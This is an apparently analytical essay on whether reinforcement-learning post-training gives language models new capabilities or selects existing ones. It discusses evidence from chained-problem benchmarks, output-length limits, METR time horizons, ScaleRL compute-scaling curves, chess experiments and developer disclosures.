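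With 128 attempts per problem, the curriculum model still clearly outperformed the starting model on chains of six, seven and eight problems, which it had not been trained on, while the model trained on single problems did not. Motwani and colleagues conclude that the curriculum taught new capabilities. The result resembles the transfer to deeper string functions that Yuan and colleagues found, and it has the same weakness, because selection among existing strategies can also raise pass@k at large k. On chains of up to five problems, single-attempt accuracy rose less than threefold, which reweighting could easily explain.

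Motwani and colleagues also use a simplified mathematical model to analyse how many answers training requires. The reliability of each parameter update depends on N · s, where N is the number of answers in the batch and s is the success rate. If training uses only full-length tasks, s shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, so N must grow exponentially. The curriculum keeps s high by adding a step only after the model has nearly mastered the earlier ones, so N needs to grow only in proportion to the final length.

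Suppose a task has 30 steps, the model initially gets each step right half the time, and the goal is to finish the whole task half the time. Ignoring constant factors, training at full length needs about 2³⁰, or a billion, answers per update. The curriculum has to raise each step's success rate to about 97.7 per cent, which takes about 43 answers per update. The proof assumes that the model doesn't forget earlier steps and that separate parameters control how reliably it works at each depth. It doesn't establish whether the resulting skill is new.

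### Pairs of competition problems

Much stronger models also do worse on chains than they would if their errors were independent. In *R-HORIZON* (2025), a benchmark and training method from the Chinese company Meituan, DeepSeek-R1 scored 87.3 per cent on single problems from AIME 2025 and 24.6 per cent on chains of five problems. If its errors were independent, it would have scored about 51 per cent on the chains.

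Ordinary reinforcement learning did little to close the gap. In one run on single mathematics problems, accuracy rose by 36.6 points on AIME 2024 but by only 9.1 points on pairs of those problems. If errors were independent and the pairs were random, accuracy on pairs would be the square of accuracy on single problems. A 36.6-point gain on single problems would then raise accuracy on pairs by at least 13.4 points (0.366²), whatever the starting score. Longer outputs also need not mean more completed steps. In the run's last stage, the token limit doubled to 32,000 and answers became much longer, but scores on single problems and pairs hardly improved.

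A separate experiment compared different training data for a 7B model that DeepSeek distilled from R1. The expected scores in the table are the squares of the single-problem scores.

| Training data | AIME 2024, single problems | Pairs, expected | Pairs, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 23% | 16.4% |
| Single problems | 57.9% | 34% | 16.7% |
| Pairs, reward for the last answer | 65.4% | 43% | 34.1% |
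| Pairs, reward only if both are right | 64.6% | 42% | 38.8% |

Rewarding only the last answer can reward models that failed an earlier problem. *R-HORIZON* links problems much as Xu and colleagues did, so the second problem keeps its original answer. Models sometimes got the last answer right after getting an earlier one wrong, which should be nearly impossible. The researchers suspect that the models had seen the original problems in training.

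Training on chains of four problems also helped with longer chains. Accuracy on chains of eight MATH500 problems rose from 11.8 to 50.6 per cent, while accuracy on single problems rose only from 93.6 to 94.6 per cent. If errors were independent, the one-point gain on single problems would have added about 5 points on chains of eight, so the rest must have come from handling a long task better. Reasoning models tended to use too many tokens on the early problems, often stopped before the last ones, and rarely looked back at earlier problems. Training on chains led the 7B model to distribute its tokens more sensibly and look back more often.

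The selection account can explain this gain, because a model that solves 12 per cent of the chains can already do everything they require. Making it succeed about four times as often doesn't depend on a rare mode.

### Limits on output length

Some models fail at long tasks because they stop writing too soon. Every example answer in supervised fine-tuning ends with an end-of-turn marker. If no example is longer than 2,000 tokens, the model gets no training on continuing past that length. Suppose it therefore has an even chance of stopping in each block of 1,000 tokens. It would then exceed 32,000 tokens in only about one in four billion answers, even if it could write each new paragraph well. In samples, the model would appear unable to write long answers, although blocking the end-of-turn marker might be enough to reveal that it can.

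Reinforcement learning can create a similar limit. Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Cache*, point out that when training has a token limit, only answers that finish within it can earn a reward. Training therefore discourages long attempts, including ones that would have succeeded with more tokens. If the model goes past the limit, it must continue from text unlike any it has trained on, and it often starts to repeat itself. Nearly all answers from their starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, ended within 16,000 tokens, and they infer that its training had not gone beyond that length.

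The method breaks a long attempt into rounds. In each round, the model reasons for up to 16,000 tokens, writes a summary of a paragraph or two, discards the reasoning, and starts again from the problem and the summary. Twelve rounds allow up to 192,000 tokens of reasoning without any single stretch of text being unusually long. In a new round, the model most often checks its earlier result and sometimes tries a different approach, so it gets repeated chances to fix mistakes.

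During training, a correct answer in any round can earn a reward. The training program also saves summaries and later restarts from them, so the model can practise late rounds without first generating all the earlier ones. The table shows accuracy on the November 2025 HMMT, a mathematics competition for school students.

| Model | One answer | Twelve rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 39.8% | 56.7% |
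| Ordinary RL with a 32,000-token limit | 48.3% | 60.2% |
| RL with summaries | – | 66.3% |

Without any training, the starting model gained 16.9 points from the rounds. Training with summaries added another 9.6. The trained model reached nearly 70 per cent with 512,000 tokens, which is 32 times the length of the longest answer it wrote in training. That ratio overstates how unfamiliar the task was, because the saved summaries had already given the model practice at later rounds.

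Wu, Qu and colleagues also tested problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts. With 256,000 tokens per attempt, split into rounds, the starting model solved 20 per cent of these problems within 16 attempts, and the trained model solved nearly 35 per cent. Sixteen attempts of that length use about as many tokens as 256 answers of 16,000 tokens each. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because another 256 short answers would probably have solved some of the problems too, but it suggests that sampling many short answers can badly underestimate what a starting model could do with a longer attempt.

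### Larger puzzles and different structures

Longer tasks sometimes require a different kind of plan as well as more steps. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* studies these two demands separately in the number puzzle Countdown. It defines length generalisation as solving puzzles with more numbers than in training, and compositional generalisation as solving puzzles of a familiar size with an arrangement of operations absent from training, such as the A/B + C forms described earlier.

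Reinforcement learning has led to both longer answers and success on longer tasks than those seen in training. After training on puzzles with three and four numbers, a 1.5B-parameter model solved 68 per cent of puzzles with five numbers and 41 per cent of those with six, given 32 attempts at each puzzle.

The structure of a solution affected its difficulty more than its length did. Take two ways of making 24 from four numbers:

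- (40 + 8) ÷ (5 − 3) has two equally simple halves.
- 6 ÷ (1 − 3 ÷ 4) has all its remaining work after the first division sign.

The trained 1.5B model was right 88 per cent of the time when its answer had the balanced structure and 61 per cent of the time when it had the other structure. The researchers attribute the gap to the need to plan ahead, because the model has to write "6 ÷" before it has written the part that makes this a good start. In a 7B model the figures were closer, at 91 and 80 per cent. Supervised fine-tuning led to a different order of difficulty, so the order doesn't depend only on the puzzles.

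A theorem prover showed a similar preference. After reinforcement learning, 29 per cent of its two-part proofs had most of the work in the second part, compared with 35 per cent of those in its fine-tuning data. This looks like ordinary selection, but nobody measured the prover's own proofs just before reinforcement learning, so some of the change may have happened earlier.

### How long a task models can complete

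METR measures the length of a task by how long human experts take to complete it, not by how long the model takes or how many steps it uses. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it would succeed half the time. By this measure, solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems in a row is not a 1,000-hour task, because many people could share the work. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem. Chained school problems fall in between, because solving each one requires the previous answer but nothing else from the earlier work.

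GPT-5, which METR added to its results in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Claude Opus 4.5 reached about 5 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026 models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

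The exact lengths are uncertain. METR's earlier set of tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours, so its November update added much longer ones. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that systematic errors in the human times could shift a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. According to Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so equal ratios of human time don't mean equal gains in ability.

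Progress has been slower on work that requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

These measurements don't show how much of the progress came from post-training, because newer models also differ in their pretraining and in the software that runs them. If the simple formula held, extending GPT-5's horizon to a 40-hour week would require about one-seventeenth as many errors per hour of human work. But GPT-5's all-or-nothing results suggest that newer models have also learned to do tasks that their predecessors always failed.

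### Whether reliable repetition is a new capability

Reliability is a capability in any practical sense. If two clerks know the same arithmetic, but one makes a mistake in every hundred additions and the other in every million, only the second can keep a large company's accounts. A developer who checks a starting model for dangerous abilities shouldn't dismiss a long task as out of reach if the model can already perform every step most of the time.

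Selection can explain the improvement only if the starting model already had a sufficiently reliable mode. Suppose that 1 per cent of its answers come from a careful mode with p = 0.999, and the rest from an ordinary mode with p = 0.99. On short tasks, the careful mode barely changes the average success rate. On a task with 1,386 steps, the careful mode succeeds a quarter of the time, so the model succeeds in about one in 400 attempts. Without the careful mode, it would succeed in about one in a million.

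Testing the starting model on longer and longer tasks can therefore reveal a careful mode that short tests miss. If errors within each mode are independent, the model finishes n steps with probability

s(n) = Σᵢ wᵢ · pᵢⁿ

where wᵢ is the weight of mode i and pᵢ is its success rate per step. As n grows, the most reliable mode accounts for nearly all the successes, and each extra step multiplies the total by almost exactly that mode's p. Reweighting changes the weights but can't raise the highest p. If the trained model's success falls more slowly with length than the starting model's does even on very long tasks, training must have improved a mode or created a better one.

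The results on chained school problems suggest such a change but don't establish it. As chains grew from two problems to five, each added problem multiplied the starting model's accuracy by 0.47 on average and the curriculum model's by 0.55. A rare careful mode could still explain the difference, because it might show up only on longer chains, almost none of which the starting model solved in one attempt.

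A model that learns to repeat a known step reliably is best described as gaining a new capability at the level of whole tasks, but not a new kind of step. Someone who thinks post-training selects among steps the model already has can agree, but must then accept that it can make complete solutions routine when the starting model would almost never produce them. Reliability also can't make up for a missing step, which may be why GPT-5 failed some tasks every time.

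## Gains that grow with reinforcement learning compute

Reinforcement learning often keeps improving a model for thousands of steps. The selection account, in which training only picks the best of the modes a model already has, can explain these steady gains because selection can be very slow. The gains should stop once training has picked that mode, so a model that is still improving after a hundred times as much training may seem to be learning something new, but selection may still be under way.

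### How long selection can take

Suppose that a model has several fixed modes and that training changes only their weights. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) works out what happens when training follows the gradient of the average reward. Each mode has an adjustable score ηᵢ, and a softmax turns the scores into weights wᵢ. The scores then change at the rate

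dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ · (rᵢ − R̄)

where rᵢ is the mode's reward and R̄ is the current average. A rare but successful mode gains slowly at first because its own weight is small. Once it dominates, the average is almost equal to its reward, so training slows down again. The average never quite reaches the best mode's reward, however long training lasts.

In an example with two modes, one is always right and the other is always wrong. If the right mode's weight rises from 10 to 90 per cent in the first day, the formula gives about 4.6 days to reach 99 per cent and 39 days to reach 99.9 per cent. The gains continue for more than a month, although they are tiny by then.

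Large gains can also persist if problems differ in how rare the right mode is. On a benchmark with four equal groups of problems, the right mode might start with a weight of 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01 per cent. If the weights change separately in each group and the first group takes a day to reach 50 per cent accuracy, the others take about 8, 76 and 750 days. Each roughly tenfold increase in training then adds about the same number of points, so accuracy plotted against the logarithm of compute is close to a straight line, even though the model has learned no new mode. If the right mode had to start with a weight of at least 1 per cent, the last two groups could not exist, and nearly all of the gain would arrive within about nine days.

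The timing also depends on the update rule. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) analyses updates that add to the log-odds of success at each step. If each step adds 0.01, the success rate takes about 460 steps to rise from 1 per cent to 50 per cent, and about 690 steps if it starts at 0.1 per cent. Rare modes therefore become common much sooner than under the first rule.

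Cheng and colleagues prove a result closer to the curves that developers publish. In their idealised model with a fixed library of strategies, two common formulas, an S-shaped curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute, both approximate the gains from selection alone. The proof assumes a single training problem and covers only part of a run. The approximation error stays below 1 per cent while the probability of picking a valid strategy changes by up to 30 percentage points.

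They also fitted both formulas to the first 200 steps of two real runs from the same base model, then continued training to step 350. The formulas were often nearly indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. After that, the run on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the run on mathematics and code flattened. A steady gain over a limited range of compute is therefore poor evidence for either formula.

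### The ScaleRL curves

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied much longer runs. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total, a GPU-hour being an hour's work by one AI chip, and developed a training recipe called ScaleRL. Most of their runs started from a model with 8 billion parameters that they had already fine-tuned on worked reasoning. They trained it on about 52,000 mathematics problems. Every 100 steps, they sampled 16 answers to each of 1,000 held-out problems and fitted the average accuracy R to the compute C:

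R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting accuracy and A is the ceiling that accuracy approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain. B sets the steepness, so the rise takes fewer doublings of compute when B is larger.

For the standard version of ScaleRL, the fit gave A = 0.610, B = 1.92 and C_mid = 2,542 GPU-hours. The table shows the curve calculated with an assumed starting accuracy of 30 per cent.

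| GPU-hours | Share of the gain completed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,271 | 21% | 36.5% |
| 2,542 | 50% | 45.5% |
| 5,084 | 79% | 54.5% |
| 10,168 | 93% | 59.0% |
| 20,336 | 98% | 60.4% |

The first two doublings add 9 points each, the third adds 4.5 and the fourth adds about 1.5. The first three rows alone form a straight line and show no sign of a ceiling.

The largest run used 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to the first half closely predicted the second. This is useful for planning but is a mild test of the formula, because little of the gain was left to predict. According to the fitted values, the run had reached about 93 per cent of its maximum gain at the halfway point and 98 per cent by the end.

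Using the formula also means assuming that a ceiling exists. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to the first half of the same run, the estimated ceiling was 100 per cent, or 74 per cent when they left out more of the early data. The S-shaped curve gave 64.5 per cent both times. They preferred the S-shaped curve because accuracy did level off near 65 per cent. But their procedure for fitting it considered only ceilings between 45 and 80 per cent, so it could not have returned 100.

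Even a real plateau may have more to do with the training problems than with the model. The runs reused the same set of problems and permanently dropped any that the model solved at least 90 per cent of the time. Progress could stop because few useful problems remained.

### What moves the ceiling

If pretraining fixes the limit, the ceiling should stay put when researchers change only the training recipe. It did not always do so:

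| Version of ScaleRL | C_mid (GPU-hours) | B | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2,542 | 1.92 | 61.0% |
| Batches of 2,048 instead of 768 | 10,909 | 1.70 | 64.5% |
| Longer answers allowed (32,000 tokens) | 11,272 | 1.89 | 64.5% |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 4,242 | 1.65 | 71.0% |

Three repeats of the standard run suggest a margin of error of about 2 points. The larger model had different pretraining, so its higher ceiling is expected under any explanation. The other two changes kept the same starting model, and both slowed training. After 2,542 GPU-hours, the run with longer answers had made only about 6 per cent of its eventual gain, while the standard run had made half, so the recipe with the lower ceiling would have looked better in a short experiment.

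The software that generates answers and the software that updates the model compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, and these small errors disturb training. The most striking gain came from computing the model's final layer more precisely, which raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent in an earlier version of the recipe. Changing the loss function also raised it considerably. Other choices, such as how to average the loss over answers or scale the advantages, mainly affected speed. The number of answers per problem had little effect on either the ceiling or speed when the total batch size stayed the same. Bansal and colleagues also found that sampling more answers per problem did not change the final performance of direct reinforcement learning.

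These categories are not firm, since whether a choice moves the ceiling seems to depend on the rest of the recipe. When Khatri and colleagues undid one choice at a time in the finished recipe, most of the ceilings stayed within the margin of error, even when they removed the precision fix. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026), a review of such experiments, lists loss design and precision among the choices that mainly affect efficiency, which fits these later experiments better than the earlier ones.

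Still, rounding errors are unrelated to what the starting model can write, so a ceiling that rises by 9 points when they shrink cannot be a property of that model alone. The selection account could survive if every recipe falls short of a single true limit and better recipes get closer to it, but a fitted ceiling would then show only that the limit is at least that high. Earlier post-training might also move the ceiling. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) treats it as depending on how much supervised fine-tuning came before reinforcement learning.

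The ScaleRL curves also plot average accuracy, which rises whether a model solves new problems or becomes more reliable on ones it could already solve.

### Pretraining loss as a predictor

Chess experiments give better evidence that pretraining sets a limit. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained small language models on records of human games. They fine-tuned the models on sample lines of play written out as reasoning, then applied GRPO to chess puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it found every move of the solution. The study covered 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, with models of 20 to 680 million parameters.

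They compared each model's score after reinforcement learning with its pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicted the moves in games it had not seen. The rank correlation was −0.93 at the lowest level of reinforcement learning compute and −0.99 at the highest, so the models that had predicted human moves best almost always solved the most puzzles. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster, with a correlation of 0.84 between the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens and the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

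Only the smallest models were trained long enough to show a plateau. Across ten runs with 20-million-parameter models, the fitted ceilings ranged from 12 to 47 per cent. Models with lower pretraining loss tended to have higher ceilings (rank correlation −0.73). All ten models were the same size and had the same kind of post-training, so the large differences must come mostly from pretraining. In a test with a 1-billion-parameter language model, a similar pattern appeared in mathematics, but only for scores and rates of improvement.

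This supports part of the selection account. In these experiments, reinforcement learning did not make up for weak pretraining, and a developer could have forecast the final ranking of the models before that training began. But models could still learn new abilities during training whose results are predictable, just as students learn new things at university even though their school grades predict their university grades. The better-pretrained models improved faster, which fits either view, since good pretraining could supply better modes to select or a better basis for learning new ones.

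The results with repeated sampling more clearly support selection as the explanation. For all but the smallest models, reinforcement learning left pass@16 nearly flat or slightly lower, and further pretraining often raised it more for the same compute. But reinforcement learning kept improving single-attempt results. Shen and colleagues estimate that the best share of compute for it rises from about 20 per cent for a 50-million-parameter model to 28 per cent for a 680-million-parameter one.

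They also looked at individual moves and concluded that, on hard puzzles, reinforcement learning raised the probability of correct moves that had been nearly absent. However, they count a move as nearly absent if the model gave it a probability below 5 per cent. A move with a probability of 4 per cent would turn up at least once in 128 attempts more than 99 per cent of the time. Many of these discoveries could therefore be selection, even with a minimum mode weight of 1 per cent. On the same hard puzzles, training also strengthened wrong moves that the model already preferred.

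### What developers have disclosed

Companies have greatly increased the compute they use for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used about 100,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75 per cent of its pretraining compute. They also cite a more than tenfold increase from OpenAI's o1 to o3. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports a tenfold increase from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4. The software company Cursor has disclosed that its Composer 1.5 model used more compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, according to *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a post on the blog of Digital Applied, a vendor.

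These budgets show that developers think the returns are worth paying for, and two companies have described those returns. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) shows pass@1 and pass@16 on the training problems rising linearly with the logarithm of the number of training steps. Accuracy on held-out tasks also rose smoothly. Meta takes the rise in pass@16 as a sign that the model became more reliable without losing variety. That is reasonable, but sixteen attempts at problems the model was training on reveal little about what it could do before that training.

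Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) is more informative because Microsoft tried to keep other models' reasoning out of the training data. It did not deliberately pretrain on text written by language models, tried to filter out any that got in, and did not distil from other companies' models. Reinforcement learning started from a model that had never trained on reasoning traces and produced steady gains over thousands of steps. The finished model scored 97.0 per cent on AIME 2025. A stronger teacher therefore cannot explain these gains. However, the pretraining data included books, academic papers and code, and a later stage emphasised mathematics and science, so the model had seen plenty of human reasoning that reinforcement learning could select from. Microsoft's published curves show single-attempt accuracy, which is not enough to determine how much of the gain came from selection.

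The ideal comparison would hold the base model fixed while post-training grows. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI did roughly this for 18 months, building o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. If this is right, post-training produced all of the improvement across these models. That would show how much post-training can add to single-attempt performance, but finding out how many of the later models' solutions the GPT-4o base model could already write would still require sampling it.

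### The cost of further gains

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Toby Ord argued that reinforcement learning would soon become too expensive to scale much further. He compared two charts that OpenAI had published for o1. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised accuracy on AIME from about 33 to 66 per cent, while a hundredfold increase in the compute used to answer raised it from about 20 to 80 per cent. Ord concluded that it takes about 10,000 times as much training compute to match the effect of 100 times as much compute at answering time.

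The estimate is rough. At 33 points per hundredfold increase, a gain of 60 points takes about 4,000 times as much training, and the later curve for o3 implies about 7,000. Either figure would be discouraging. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning cost almost nothing while it was a tiny part of the budget, but once it matches pretraining, the next tenfold increase makes the whole training run 5.5 times as expensive. Ord read a chart from xAI as showing that Grok 4 had already reached that point. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, Epoch AI also expected the rapid growth of post-training compute to last little more than a year.

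Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that Ord's estimate rests on a few points read from charts with one unnumbered axis. Better algorithms can also make the curve much steeper. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, accuracy rose more than twice as fast with ScaleRL as with GRPO. Epoch AI agrees that letting a model think for longer is often cheaper when that is enough to solve the task. But it adds that reinforcement learning has made some tasks possible, including many of METR's, that no amount of extra thinking had allowed before. A careful demonstration of this would be strong evidence against the selection account, but Epoch AI offers it as a general observation, without a test that compares a starting model and its trained version on the same budget.

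Ord attributes most of the first reasoning models' improvement to longer chains of thought, about 30 times as long in his example, and a smaller part to better answers at the same length. Training could select an existing habit of longer reasoning or have to build one up, and we can't tell which from the amount of compute used. Diminishing returns don't favour selection either, because pretraining also needs far more compute for each further improvement. Compute rose roughly a hundredfold between successive GPT models from GPT-1 to GPT-4, and people still credit pretraining with adding abilities.

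### New mathematics from frontier models

In 2026, frontier models began to solve open research problems in mathematics. In October, for example, OpenAI released manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 problems, Retraction Watch reported. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.

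The model could not have copied these solutions from the pretraining data if they did not yet exist. But a base model can combine familiar methods into a proof that nobody has written, which is consistent with the selection account. The dispute is about how often it does so. The results show what pretraining, post-training and a large amount of computation at answering time can achieve together, but they do not establish that post-training created the ability to find the solutions.

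To separate these contributions, OpenAI would have to sample the base model on the same problems, with the same tools, compute limit and proof checking. If it sampled a thousand attempts at each of the 372 problems and all 372,000 failed, the base model's average success rate would probably be below 0.0008 per cent. OpenAI would also have to sample new attempts from the trained model, because the list includes only problems that model had already solved, and some of those successes may have been lucky.
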